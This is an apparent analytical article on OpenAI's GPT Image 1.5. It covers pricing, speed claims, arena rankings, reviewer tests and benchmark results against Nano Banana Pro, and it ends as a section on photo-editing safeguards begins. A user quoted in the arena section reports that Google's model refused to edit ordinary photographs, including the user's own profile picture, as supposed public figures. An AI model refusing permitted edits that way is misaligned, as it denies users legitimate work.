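| Item | GPT Image 1.5, low fidelity | GPT Image 1.5, high fidelity | GPT Image 1, low fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $0.00030 | $0.00030 | $0.00030 |
| Input photograph | $0.00155 | $0.03483 | $0.00194 |
| Text written by the model | $0.00400 | $0.00400 | none |
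| Output picture | $0.03379 | $0.03379 | $0.04224 |
| Total | $0.03964 | $0.07292 | $0.04448 |

At low fidelity, this edit cost about 11% less with the new model than with the old one. The charge for unseen text offset much of the 20% discount. At high fidelity, the input photograph cost slightly more than the image the model made from it.

Until OpenAI fixed the fault in the edit function on 9 January 2026, developers paid for high fidelity even if they had chosen low. For the edit in the table, that made GPT Image 1.5 about 64% more expensive than GPT Image 1 on its default setting. A developer in another thread on OpenAI's forum used both models to combine three small square pictures into one. The input came to 194 image tokens per picture on GPT Image 1 and 4,354 on GPT Image 1.5, for totals of 582 and 13,062. At the listed prices, the input cost rose from 0.6 cents to 10.4 cents. In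 return, high fidelity should have preserved developers' pictures better.

### Two real bills

On 21 December 2025, Willison used the API to make a picture of a raccoon playing a double bass in a jazz bar and reported a total cost of $0.2041, without a breakdown. The amount suggests a high-quality picture that was not square. A high-quality portrait picture costs $0.1997, which leaves 0.44 cents. The short prompt accounts for less than a hundredth of a cent, and the rest would pay for about 435 tokens of unseen text, within the range that the forum developer reported. With a landscape picture, the remainder would pay for about 535 tokens, slightly above that range. A square picture would leave seven cents, enough for some 7,000 tokens, which is far above the range.

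The forum developer's own example is an edit with four input pictures, one square and three rectangular, and a medium-quality square output:

- 122 text tokens in the prompt cost $0.00061
- 24,043 input image tokens cost $0.192344
- 448 tokens of unseen text cost $0.00448
- 1,056 output image tokens cost $0.033792

The total is $0.231226, and the input count also fits OpenAI's rule. The square picture accounts for 4,354 tokens and the others for 6,563 each, because each needed two squares to cover it and carried the larger surcharge. The inputs made up 83% of the cost and the finished picture 15%. At low fidelity, the four inputs would have used 1,163 tokens and the whole request would have cost less than five cents.

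The developer calculated this total from token counts that the API reported, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI counted tokens than of what it finally charged. The same post reports that input tokens doubled from 4,354 to 8,708 when the developer asked for two versions of an edit in one request, so OpenAI charged for the same photograph twice.

### The price of Nano Banana Pro

OpenAI's price cut made its price for a square picture almost the same as Google's. Without the cut, OpenAI would have charged about a quarter more. Willison's blog post on Nano Banana Pro, published the day Google released the model, gave its price as 13.4 cents for a picture at 1K or 2K resolution and 24 cents at 4K. A 1K picture is about 1024 by 1024 pixels, and GPT Image 1.5 cost 13.3 cents for that size at high quality. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists the same prices per thousand images: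 $133 for GPT Image 1.5, $134 for Nano Banana Pro and $167 for GPT Image 1.

Prices per token don't show which model was cheaper, because OpenAI's and Google's tokens are different units. Google charged $120 per million image tokens, nearly four times OpenAI's price, but its model used only 1,120 tokens per picture.

Google was much cheaper for larger pictures. It charged the same 13.4 cents for images up to 2048 by 2048 pixels, which have four times as many pixels as OpenAI's square format. The largest formats on OpenAI's price list for GPT Image 1.5, 1024 by 1536 and 1536 by 1024 pixels, cost about 20 cents at high quality.

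Google also charged far less for input pictures, about 0.11 cents each. Four reference pictures would have added less than half a cent to the price of a Nano Banana Pro image, compared with 19 cents in the forum developer's example. This difference would have mattered much more to an online shop that combined several product photographs in every picture than the tenth of a cent between the basic prices.

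OpenAI was cheaper for drafts. A low-quality square picture cost less than one cent and a medium-quality one cost 3.4 cents. Nano Banana Pro had no cheaper quality setting, so Google's alternative was the original Nano Banana, at 3.9 cents a picture.

### "Up to 4x faster"

OpenAI claimed that the model generated images "up to 4x faster" but gave no baseline, quality setting or table of timings. The baseline was presumably GPT Image 1. Windows Central's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT images 4x faster and easier on the eyes* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's announcement on X, which dropped "up to" and promised "4x faster than before". "Up to" describes the best case, so a typical request could have gained much less. OpenAI did name the version it was comparing with when it announced a later model in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

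OpenAI's documentation suggests some improvement in speed, since it rates GPT Image 1 "slowest" and the new model "medium". But the two models had the same rate limits, from five images a minute for the smallest paying customers to 250 for the largest, so a developer already at the limit could not generate more images by switching.

The token counts offer a clue to where the speed came from. OpenAI's guide says that the time needed for an image is proportional to the number of tokens. Allowing for a fixed delay at the start, this means roughly:

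time for an image ≈ fixed delay + number of tokens × time per token

The number of tokens billed did not change, so the speed gain probably came from producing each token faster. OpenAI could have done this with a smaller or more efficient model, better software or more computing power. But the token counts do not prove that each token was produced faster, because they are units for billing. OpenAI could have changed how many steps the model takes and kept the old counts to keep its prices simple.

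Switching from high to medium quality could also produce almost the same speed-up without any technical improvement, because a high-quality square picture has 3.9 times as many tokens as a medium one. There is no evidence that OpenAI compared speeds at different quality settings, but a fourfold gain means little unless the setting is known.

Independent timings exist only for the new model. IMG.LY, which sells image-editing software, ran 37 prompts three times each and measured a median of 34.0 seconds per image (*GPT Image 1.5 Benchmark Results*). It used the model through fal, a reseller, so the figure may include delays on fal's side. IMG.LY does not state the quality setting, but its cost of 12 cents per image suggests high quality. Segmind, another reseller, reports an average of about 32 seconds for a high-quality image on its own service but does not say how many images it timed.

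If 34 seconds were a fourfold improvement, GPT Image 1 would have needed about 136 seconds for the same pictures. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that images often took up to a minute, and 34 seconds is less than twice as fast as a full minute. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's warning was about ChatGPT, while IMG.LY's test used an outside service and its own prompts. The timings are consistent with a clear improvement but do not confirm that high-quality pictures typically arrived four times sooner.

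## Blind votes and first comparisons, December 2025 and January 2026

GPT Image 1.5 entered the public rankings of image models in first place, but many people who tried it that week preferred Nano Banana Pro. The rankings come from websites called arenas, where visitors compare pictures without knowing which models made them. OpenAI's lead was small when the scores are read as percentages, so the rankings and these opinions disagree much less than they first appear to.

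### How votes become scores

In a typical image arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets two pictures from two unnamed models. The site shows which model made each picture only after the visitor picks the better one. In an editing arena, the visitor also supplies a picture to change.

The arenas turn these votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each image model a strength, s. It assumes that people prefer model A to model B with this probability:

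P(A preferred) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A computer then searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. Design Arena's *Methodology* converts each strength to a rating of 400 × log₁₀(s). If d is A's rating minus B's, the probability becomes:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Brain Drip gives the same formula for Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap of 0 points predicts an even split, 100 points predicts 64% for the stronger model, and 400 points predicts 91%.

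The formula applies to all three arenas. Design Arena publishes the conversion itself. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a Bradley–Terry model with results on an Elo scale, and LMArena, since renamed Arena, fits its votes the same way.

But a score can only be compared with others from the same arena. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so each site can choose its own baseline. Visitors, prompts and rival models also differ between sites.

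The percentages are also predictions rather than counts of votes between two particular models. A Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that have rarely been paired by using their results against the same other models. Where a site allows ties, the percentage is closer to an average score in which a tie counts as half a win.

### First place in three arenas

LMArena added gpt-image-1.5 to its text-to-image and editing rankings on launch day, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It added chatgpt-image-latest, the name that pointed to the model in ChatGPT, only to the editing rankings.

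Smol AI's *OpenAI GPT Image-1.5 claims to beat Nano Banana Pro*, a newsletter summary of the launch, reports a text-to-image score of 1277 for GPT Image 1.5. The score soon fell to 1264, give or take 7, based on 8,871 votes in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), last updated on 16 December. Two versions of Nano Banana Pro shared second place at 1235, a standard one and one that made larger, 2K pictures, so the extra resolution seems to have made no difference to voters. The standard version had 43,546 votes and the 2K version had 13,764.

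LMArena initially gave chatgpt-image-latest 1409 points for editing and Nano Banana Pro 1406. The table shows the results predicted from these gaps and from those in a copy of the rankings in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). The February rows use the 2K version of Nano Banana Pro, which then scored higher than the other version.

| LMArena ranking | OpenAI | Nano Banana Pro | Gap | Predicted preference for OpenAI |
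|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image, December 2025 | 1264 | 1235 | 29 | 54.2% |
| Editing, December 2025 | 1409 | 1406 | 3 | 50.4% |
| Text-to-image, February 2026 | 1248 | 1237 | 11 | 51.6% |
| Editing, February 2026 | 1413 | 1400 | 13 | 51.9% |

GPT Image 1.5, ranked first in December, therefore won about 54 of every 100 text-to-image comparisons with Nano Banana Pro. The two were nearly tied in editing.

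Such gaps are easy to overstate. WaveSpeedAI, which resells image models, says in *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026* that a model with a 10-point lead would win roughly 55–60% of comparisons, but the Elo formula gives 51.4%. A model needs a lead of about 35 points to reach 55%, and about 70 to reach 60%.

The improvement over GPT Image 1 was much larger. In February the older model scored 1115 in text-to-image and 1147 in editing. Those scores predict that people would prefer gpt-image-1.5 about 68% of the time for new pictures and 80% for edits, which fits OpenAI's emphasis on editing.

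OpenAI also ranked first in the other two arenas. Smol AI reports a score of 1272 at Artificial Analysis, which still relied on public votes in 2025. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* describes the site's original system, in which anyone could vote and receive a personal ranking of models after 30 votes. Artificial Analysis has since switched to screened evaluators and changed its baseline, so its current scores cannot be compared with December's.

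GPT Image 1.5 scored 1344 points on Design Arena. Aigazine reports the same score, with Flux.2, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs, second at about 1266 and Nano Banana Pro third. A 78-point lead predicts that voters would prefer GPT Image 1.5 in 61% of comparisons with Flux.2, a far clearer win than on LMArena. But LMArena placed Nano Banana Pro 67 points above the best version of Flux.2. Aigazine notes that some observers doubted whether the order of those two models matched what people saw in practice.

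Design Arena's format may account for part of the difference. Each session runs four models through a small tournament of two opening matches, a match between the winners, a match between the losers, and a tie-breaker. One person can therefore cast five votes on a single prompt. The site focuses on design, so its visitors may also ask for different kinds of pictures.

### An astronaut, two parrots and a page of code

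Reviewers who compared the models could check things a vote does not record, such as whether a label was spelled correctly. But they each tried only a few prompts and knew which model had made each picture.

The Decoder tested the models with a deliberately unusual scene, a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger and, behind them, a horse riding an astronaut. Pictures of people on horses are common and the reverse is almost unknown, so models tend to draw the astronaut riding the horse. GPT Image 1 made this mistake, but GPT Image 1.5 got it right and did about as well as Nano Banana Pro. The prompt states three times that the horse is the rider, so it tests whether a model can draw an unfamiliar arrangement more than whether it can interpret an ambiguous request.

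The Decoder also uploaded a photo of a man and asked for a picture of him in a Santa Claus costume, holding two dachshunds in a winter wonderland full of dachshunds. OpenAI's picture looked like a polished photo shoot, while Google's followed the request more literally and looked more like a casual snapshot. When The Decoder asked ChatGPT to zoom out and imitate an everyday smartphone photo, the result looked more natural, so the polish was partly a default that users could change. The Decoder cautioned that the difference might come down to prompting.

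Willison tested editing by giving both models a photograph of a ceramics stall at a farmers' market and the instruction "Add two kakapos inspecting the pots". Kākāpō are large, flightless parrots from New Zealand. Both models added a convincing pair and kept the stall recognisable. Willison gave ChatGPT a light-hearted win because its parrots were "a little chonkier".

Willison was less impressed by an infographic. He asked ChatGPT to explain how Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing data, works, then told it to search for more information and try again. The second version had four numbered steps with mostly clean lettering, but the small print at the bottom contained errors. "Including" was missing a letter and was followed by the meaningless "chaps, charts authentication", and a phrase about who can access data appeared as "who s an access". Willison still judged both companies'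 models usable for graphics with a lot of text.

The sharpest criticism came from the blogger Max Woolf (2025), in *Nano Banana Pro is the best AI image generator, with caveats*. Woolf asked for a picture of a short Python program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, with correct indentation and different colours for different parts of the code. Nano Banana Pro indented the code correctly, coloured it imperfectly and added an unrequested test. GPT Image 1.5 coloured it badly, left out the function's parameter and put stray minus signs in front of the return statements, a syntax error that would stop the program from running. Woolf noted that GPT Image 1.5 led on LMArena but concluded that it had trouble following complex prompts.

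Woolf had developed these tests around the strengths and weaknesses of Google's original Nano Banana, which may have favoured its successor, Nano Banana Pro. In OpenAI's favour, Woolf wrote in a launch-day comment that Nano Banana Pro stopped following prompts for grids larger than four by four, whereas OpenAI had advertised a six-by-six grid.

Techlicious, a consumer technology site, gave a milder review. It found GPT Image 1.5 more useful than before, especially for people who refine a picture repeatedly, but said Gemini still felt faster and followed some instructions more precisely.

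### Users who preferred Nano Banana Pro

Smol AI reported in its headline that the model was first in every arena but "completely fails Vibe Checks", a reference to people's informal impressions. It described feedback on Twitter, Reddit and Discord as largely negative in comparison with Nano Banana Pro. It did not count the comments, and disappointed people may be more likely to post.

In the launch-day discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, Woolf (posting as minimaxir) called the new model better than Nano Banana but "MUCH worse" than Nano Banana Pro. Another user, qingcharles, whose comment appears in the copy of the thread on frontpage, thought the two models' image quality was equal but that OpenAI's was far worse at following prompts. When asked for two people in a rowing boat, it drew a small round boat that they barely fitted into.

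Others in the thread disagreed. A user who is half Indian wrote that Nano Banana kept turning his face into that of a "prototypical Indian man", while the new model preserved his appearance. Another complained that Google's model refused to edit ordinary photographs, including the user's own profile picture, on the grounds that they showed public figures. A third remade the poster for the film *Lord of War* with computer parts in place of its mosaic of bullets, and found that GPT Image 1.5 followed the instructions more closely than Nano Banana Pro.

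The most systematic evidence in the thread came from a user called vunderba, who runs GenAI Showdown, a set of pass-or-fail tests. The new model passed 8 of 12 editing tests, up from 4 for GPT Image 1, but only 9 of 14 tests of making new pictures, down from 11. The tester allows several attempts and rewords prompts that a model misunderstands, so a pass means the model can produce the picture with some help. The drop of two tests could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that OpenAI had improved instruction-following for new pictures.

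Some disagreement is to be expected given the arena scores. If people prefer GPT Image 1.5 in 54% of comparisons, someone who tries ten prompts has about a 28% chance of seeing Nano Banana Pro win most of them, and a 24% chance of a tie. Thousands of people could therefore honestly report that Google's model was better without contradicting the ranking. Chance is a weaker explanation for why several testers found the same weakness with complicated instructions.

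### Early votes

One possible explanation is that the first scores were too high. A study described by the University of Michigan (2025) found that rankings can overrate a new model that has had few comparisons. "You need many, many games to know what the truth is," said Jason Mars, one of the researchers. The researchers considered Bradley–Terry a good choice for large data sets in which every model has a similar number of comparisons. On LMArena in December, Nano Banana had 73 times as many votes as GPT Image 1.5.

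The effect of chance is fairly easy to estimate. For two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error after n votes is roughly:

680 ÷ √n points

With 8,871 votes, the margin of error is about 7 points, which matches the figure LMArena published. That margin alone can't explain a 29-point lead. Design Arena's result is less certain because the reports give no vote count. The site usually labels a model preliminary until it has 200 comparisons, and even then the margin of error would be about 48 points.

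LMArena's early votes may also have differed from later ones. The model already had nearly 9,000 votes on launch day, which suggests that the site had been testing it anonymously beforehand. One Hacker News user recalled that the model was "immediately apparent" as OpenAI's from its look in LMArena. If many visitors could recognise it, the votes were not fully blind, though recognition could have raised or lowered its score. Since September 2025, LMArena has marked scores from such anonymous tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release.

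By February, GPT Image 1.5 had 41,719 votes and its lead over Nano Banana Pro had shrunk from 29 points to 11. Its own score had fallen by 16 points, more than twice the original margin of error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new votes may not be the only cause, because on 13 January the site also began removing duplicate votes in text-to-image and applying its other filters more consistently. Early votes probably exaggerated OpenAI's lead, but the model was still in first place with almost five times as many votes.

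### Polish and short prompts

Voters may also have favored pictures that looked impressive at first glance, even over more believable ones. The Decoder's comparison supports this idea, since OpenAI's model produced the more polished-looking pictures by default.

GPT Image 1's results also fit this explanation. LMArena's scores implied that people would prefer GPT Image 1.5's pictures to GPT Image 1's about two-thirds of the time, yet the new model passed no more of GenAI Showdown's tests for creating new pictures than the old one did. People seem to have preferred it for something other than how closely it followed the prompt, perhaps its more natural colours and better faces.

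If polish decided the votes, it should help less in editing, where voters can compare the result with the original and notice unwanted changes. In February gpt-image-1.5 led Nano Banana Pro's 2K version by 11 points for new pictures but trailed it by 10 in editing. That fits the explanation, but chatgpt-image-latest, probably a very similar model, ranked first in editing. LMArena's scores do not record why people chose one image over another, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

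The prompts are another likely cause. LMArena's visitors wrote many of them, and few people would ask for a correctly coloured computer program or a scene with a dozen conditions. In a later article on its image rankings, Arena acknowledged that vague or malformed prompts add noise and can distort the results. On 9 February 2026 it introduced a filter for such prompts and separate rankings by type of prompt.

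Votes cast more or less at random push every result towards 50%, which makes a real lead look smaller but would not alone have put the wrong model first. But short prompts could also consistently favour one model, if it is better at filling in attractive details nobody specified.

A made-up example shows how this could reconcile the votes with the complaints. Suppose that 80% of prompts are simple and people prefer OpenAI's picture for 57% of them, while for the complex remainder they prefer it only 42% of the time:

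0.80 × 57% + 0.20 × 42% = 54%

OpenAI's model could lead by the margin LMArena reported and still lose clearly on the prompts that mattered to Woolf. In December, no arena published the figures needed to test this explanation, but it fits both the rankings and the hands-on results better than assuming one side was wrong.

### The API model and the one in ChatGPT

The arenas might also have tested a better model than the one ordinary users got. OpenAI said the new model in ChatGPT was available in the API as GPT Image 1.5, which implies they were the same. In ChatGPT, however, a language model passes the request to the image generator and may reword it first.

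The two versions seem to have differed somewhat, judging by LMArena's editing scores. In February, chatgpt-image-latest had 1413 points (±4) and gpt-image-1.5 had 1390 (±4). The 23-point gap is too large to be chance, but it predicts that voters would prefer chatgpt-image-latest only 53% of the time. The cause could be a different version of the model or different handling of prompts.

The version named after ChatGPT scored higher, so the difference in scores can't explain the complaints. Developers also found faults without using ChatGPT. GenAI Showdown made its pictures through the API, and the new model failed 5 of the 14 tests of generating new pictures.

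## Benchmark studies of 2026

In 2026, researchers tested GPT Image 1.5 on benchmarks, which give every model the same set of prompts and, unlike arena votes, can test one ability at a time. Three studies found that the model wrote English text well and Chinese text badly, roughly matched Nano Banana Pro at generating new images, and fell well behind it on edits that required reasoning.

### Two ways to check lettering

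Character recognition is the technique that turns a scanned page into editable text. A program reads the lettering in a generated picture and compares it with the text in the prompt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA-Image*, a report on another image model, use two common measures. Word accuracy is the share of requested words that appear correctly. Normalised edit distance depends on how many characters one would have to add, remove or replace to correct the text, and researchers often express it as a similarity:

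similarity = 1 − (number of corrections ÷ length of the longer text)

If a shop sign should read "OPEN DAILY" but the model writes "OPEN DIALY", one of the two words is right, so word accuracy is 50%. Two of the ten characters need replacing, so the similarity is 80%.

The text-recognition program can misread tiny or ornate lettering and count a correct word as wrong. Its list of recognised words also doesn't show where they appear in the image, such as whether the opening hours are on the door or on the menu.

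An automated judge can check placement and legibility as well as spelling. Researchers give an AI model the picture, the requested text and marking instructions, and it returns ratings. But these models are good at guessing what a misspelt word should have been, so they may overlook the mistake. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *WeGenBench* that automated judges frequently accept wrong lettering, and they use both methods in their benchmark of 4,000 prompts.

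### Good English, poor Chinese

The most detailed test of GPT Image 1.5's lettering is *UltraText Bench* (2026), which has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The prompts describe 24 kinds of scene, including menus, receipts, newspapers and web pages, and give the exact text for four to twelve separate areas of each picture. The study compared 24 model configurations and planned four pictures for each prompt. It ran GPT Image 1.5 at high quality.

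The prompts have three difficulty levels, called Hard, Very Hard and Extreme. Higher levels have more text and more areas. Extreme prompts in English average 2,387 characters spread over about nine areas.

An automated judge called Q-Judger, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, rated each picture. The study combined its ratings into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × fidelity + 0.30 × clarity + 0.05 × spatial quality + 0.05 × scene quality

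Fidelity measures whether the text is correct and complete, and clarity measures whether it is sharp and legible. Spatial quality covers position and layout, while scene quality covers how naturally the text fits the sign, page or screen. The score is an average of ratings, so a score of 77 does not mean that 77% of the characters were correct.

| Language and level | Average characters | GPT Image 1 | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 |
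|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Hard | 490 | 75.81 | 97.28 | 99.73 |
| English, Very Hard | 1,023 | 61.37 | 92.32 | 99.58 |
| English, Extreme | 2,387 | 37.92 | 77.21 | 99.36 |
| Chinese, Hard | 395 | 30.49 | 39.18 | 99.32 |
| Chinese, Very Hard | 627 | 12.79 | 23.54 | 99.48 |
| Chinese, Extreme | 744 | 9.06 | 18.22 | 98.61 |

In English, GPT Image 1.5 scored twice as high as its predecessor at the hardest level and ranked fifth among the 24 configurations. This supports OpenAI's claim that the model could render denser text. The hardest English prompts contain roughly 400 words, about as many as the newspaper article OpenAI used as a demonstration.

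GPT Image 1.5 came seventeenth at the hardest level in Chinese. It scored 59 points lower in Chinese than in English, but language is not the only difference, because the researchers wrote the two sets of prompts separately and gave them different content. The amount of text cannot explain the gap, since the Chinese prompts averaged 395 characters and the English prompts 2,387.

Other models could write dense Chinese text, although some extra difficulty is to be expected because Chinese has thousands of characters, many of them more intricate than any Latin letter. Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, a model that anyone can download, scored 83.23 on the hardest Chinese prompts and only 57.67 on the hardest English ones. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 wrote dense Chinese text almost perfectly.

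GPT Image 1.5 seems to have inherited the weakness from GPT Image 1. Chen and colleagues list the older model's scores on LongText-Bench, an earlier benchmark, as 0.956 in English and 0.619 in Chinese. LongText-Bench uses an AI model to transcribe the lettering and then compares the transcript with the prompt, so this earlier gap does not depend on Q-Judger.

The model probably understood Chinese requests well enough. On the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which has matching prompts in Chinese and English, it scored 61.72 for following prompts in Chinese and 61.39 in English. Its main difficulty was drawing Chinese characters.

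OpenAI admitted at launch that the model had trouble with different languages, but did not indicate how large the problem was. A restaurant could have used GPT Image 1.5 for an English menu after careful proofreading, but a long Chinese menu would probably have been unusable.

### What five points mean

Researchers also needed new tests of instruction-following. GenEval, the benchmark on which GPT Image 1 scored 0.84 in spring 2025, had become less useful because many models now had similarly high scores. Chen and colleagues add that its rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences.

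Li and colleagues published benchmark scores for GPT Image 1, GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 of 54.07, 59.65 and 64.69 with Chinese prompts, and 54.24, 60.42 and 65.23 with English prompts. Another study gives most weight to the same Chinese scores, so it does not provide a second, independent measurement.

Li and colleagues work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen image models. They tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, in both languages. Q-Judger checks each picture on up to 56 points, such as the number of objects, human anatomy and the accuracy of text. A clear defect earns 0, a pass 60 and an excellent result 100. The benchmark leaves out checks that don't apply, then averages the remaining scores by ability and by broader area.

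When a check changes from a fail to a pass, its score rises by 60. A five-point increase in the average is therefore equivalent to about one check in twelve changing from fail to pass:

5 ÷ 60 ≈ 1/12

About one check in eight would have to move from pass to excellent to account for the whole increase. Both figures are approximate because the grouping gives some checks more weight than others. A five-point increase is still substantial on this benchmark, where 16.5 points separated the best and worst models on Chinese prompts.

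A model that passed every check without excelling at any would score exactly 60. GPT Image 1.5 scored about 60 through a mixture of excellent results and failures, so its score is not a pass rate. The best model scored only 20.9 for anatomy on Chinese prompts, which means that GPT Image 1.5 failed that check at least 65% of the time. All these models shared the fault that the developer noticed in December when counting people with three arms.

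The English results by area show where GPT Image 1.5 improved and how it compared with Google's model:

| Area | GPT Image 1 | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 52.50 | 55.78 | 55.30 |
| Aesthetics | 55.77 | 62.87 | 61.38 |
| Following the prompt | 55.35 | 61.39 | 60.30 |
| Real-world fidelity | 48.25 | 55.86 | 55.91 |
| Creative generation | 57.29 | 67.06 | 64.54 |
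| Overall | 54.24 | 60.42 | 59.33 |

The six-point gain in prompt-following supports OpenAI's claim that the model follows instructions more reliably. GenAI Showdown found no such gain in December, but it used 14 tests, and a thousand prompts are better evidence of how the model typically behaves.

The model also improved almost as much at following prompts as it did in aesthetics, so polish alone is less likely to explain its success with voters.

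GPT Image 1.5's lead over Nano Banana Pro on this test is too small to mean much. Li and colleagues compared Q-Judger's ranking of the 18 models with one by human experts and found a rank correlation of 0.90 for English prompts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is a strong match, but sixteen of the models could still be two places out of position.

### Edits that require inference

Google's model was clearly better at edits where it had to work out what to change instead of being told exactly. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 models and editing systems on 1,000 such edits in October 2026. In one path-searching task, the model has to find a route that obeys the given rules and draw it in the picture. Other tasks involve reading a clock or calendar, or predicting what an object will look like after damage.

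The study rates each edit from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether it carries out the instruction, whether it preserves everything unrelated to it, and whether the changed part looks plausible. An edit counts as solved only if it scores 5 on all three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the first two criteria, and a smaller Gemini model rated the third. The table gives the percentage of edits solved with English instructions.

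| Type of reasoning | Edits | GPT Image 1 | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | 200 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Cause and effect | 200 | 49.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 71.0 |
| Space | 200 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| Logic | 200 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 36.0 |
| Counterfactual | 100 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 47.0 | 65.0 |
| Mixed, over several edits | 100 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 38.0 |
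| All | 1,000 | 31.8 | 40.6 | 36.8 | 54.6 |

GPT Image 1.5 improved on its predecessor in every category. It scored slightly higher than the original Nano Banana with English instructions, but the two were almost equal with Chinese instructions, at 37.1% and 36.6%.

Nano Banana Pro solved 140 more edits than GPT Image 1.5. The logic and mixed categories accounted for 82 of the 140, though they make up only 30% of the test. Nano Banana Pro solved 41.5% of the tasks with explicit rules, such as puzzles and path searching, while GPT Image 1.5 solved 8.9%.

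GPT Image 1.5 solved 80.0% of the edits that required common knowledge about the everyday consequences of an action or event, such as damage to an object or a change in its physical state. No other closed-source model scored as high, and Nano Banana Pro solved 77.5%. GPT Image 1.5 did much worse on puzzles, rarely finding the solution and then drawing it correctly.

### Measuring preservation

OpenAI's main promise was that edits would leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A combined score tests this only indirectly, because a model can get a puzzle wrong and still preserve everything else perfectly. Yang and colleagues found that the leading commercial models were generally strong on preservation and plausibility but had more trouble working out what edit to make.

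An edit counts as solved only if it gets full marks for preservation, so GPT Image 1.5 must have received full marks for preservation on at least 40.6% of all the edits and at least 80% of those about everyday consequences. The true shares could be much higher.

*WeGenEditBench*, described in *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), scores preservation separately from instruction following. An automated judge works through a checklist for each edit and deducts up to five points per item. If a user asks for a pair of boots and an ornament to be made silver and the model changes only the boots, it loses points for instruction following. It also loses points for preservation if it alters something that should have stayed the same.

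Automated judges are less reliable at checking preservation than at checking instructions. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) did not test GPT Image 1.5, but it compared how judges and people chose the better of two edits. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human choice about 80% of the time on instructions and only 60% on preservation. The researchers kept only pairs on which all five people agreed, so the judge was missing differences that people could see.

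This matches the warning by Yan and colleagues in spring 2025 that AI graders overlook changes in proportions and colour. Arena voters strongly favoured GPT Image 1.5 over GPT Image 1 for editing. Their votes may therefore be better evidence that preservation improved, although they gave no reasons.

### Judges, makers and settings

Q-Judger also misjudged text in examples shown in *UltraText Bench*. It gave a picture of a chat zero for accuracy and completeness although some of the requested text was there, and it gave a picture of computer code full marks despite damaged small characters. Ten people helped check the automatic scores, but the study does not report how often they agreed with the judge. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 77 to 18, but they make differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

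Q-Judger scored the images in both *UltraText Bench* and the Alibaba study. If it favours a certain look or style, both sets of results may share that bias.

A company that sells image models may design a test that favours them. The ranking in Alibaba's study shows no obvious favouritism, since the company's best model, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, came fifth, behind GPT Image 1.5. However, a model's rank also depends on which tasks a test includes. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) introduces an editing benchmark built by the model's developers, on which FireRed ranks first among open-source models. In one comparison in the report, FireRed also has the highest preservation score of all the methods. On the reasoning test by Yang and colleagues, the same model solved 16.3% of the edits, less than half as many as GPT Image 1.5. Both results can be correct because the tests measure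 different abilities.

Google's AI models graded the pictures in that reasoning test, including those from Google's own image models. This could have favored Nano Banana Pro, but a later OpenAI model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, ranked first, solving 56.6% of the edits.

Li et al. and Yang et al. list GPT Image 1.5 without a quality setting, which is another source of uncertainty. A setting below high could have hurt the model's results, especially for small details. However, the setting did not always determine which model scored higher. On *UltraText Bench*, GPT Image 2 at low quality scored 99.35 overall, while GPT Image 1.5 at high quality scored 57.96.

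### Benchmarks and votes

In both the benchmarks and the arena votes, GPT Image 1.5 was a large improvement on GPT Image 1 and was about as good as Nano Banana Pro at making new pictures. LMArena's voters only slightly preferred GPT Image 1.5 to Nano Banana Pro, and the two scored about a point apart in the Alibaba study.

In the Alibaba study, Li and colleagues also ranked Nano Banana Pro above Flux.2, as LMArena did but Design Arena did not. In English, Nano Banana Pro scored 59.33 and the strongest version of Flux.2 they tested scored 56.14.

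The editing results are harder to reconcile. LMArena's voters saw little difference between OpenAI's and Google's models, but Nano Banana Pro was 14 percentage points ahead in the reasoning test. This is probably partly because most people ask for a specific change and seldom for an edit that requires reasoning. The scoring also differs, since a voter only picks the better picture, while an edit fails the benchmark if it falls short on any criterion.

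This supports the idea that GPT Image 1.5 could win votes on simple requests and still disappoint people who gave it complicated ones. It doesn't explain everything, because Nano Banana Pro also led by 5.5 to 12 points in GPT Image 1.5's four best categories.

The model's weakness in Chinese text is consistent with its first place on LMArena. An arena's overall score combines all kinds of requests, so a model can rank first while failing at something few voters ask for. The separate language scores were a much better guide than that ranking for someone designing a Chinese poster.

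## Fake photographs, safeguards and detection

GPT Image 1.5 could change part of a photograph while keeping the person's face and the lighting much as they were, which made it useful for both editing photographs and making convincing fakes. OpenAI published little about how it guarded this model against misuse. The best evidence comes from its safety report on the next model and from two outside studies, one on requests for harmful pictures and one on how well AI models recognise generated faces.

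### Edited photographs of real people

In its launch post, OpenAI promised "more believable clothing and hairstyle try-ons". The same ability serves a customer who wants to see herself in a new coat and a stranger who wants to see her with most of her clothes removed. A photograph does not show who uploaded it or whether the person in it agreed to the edit.

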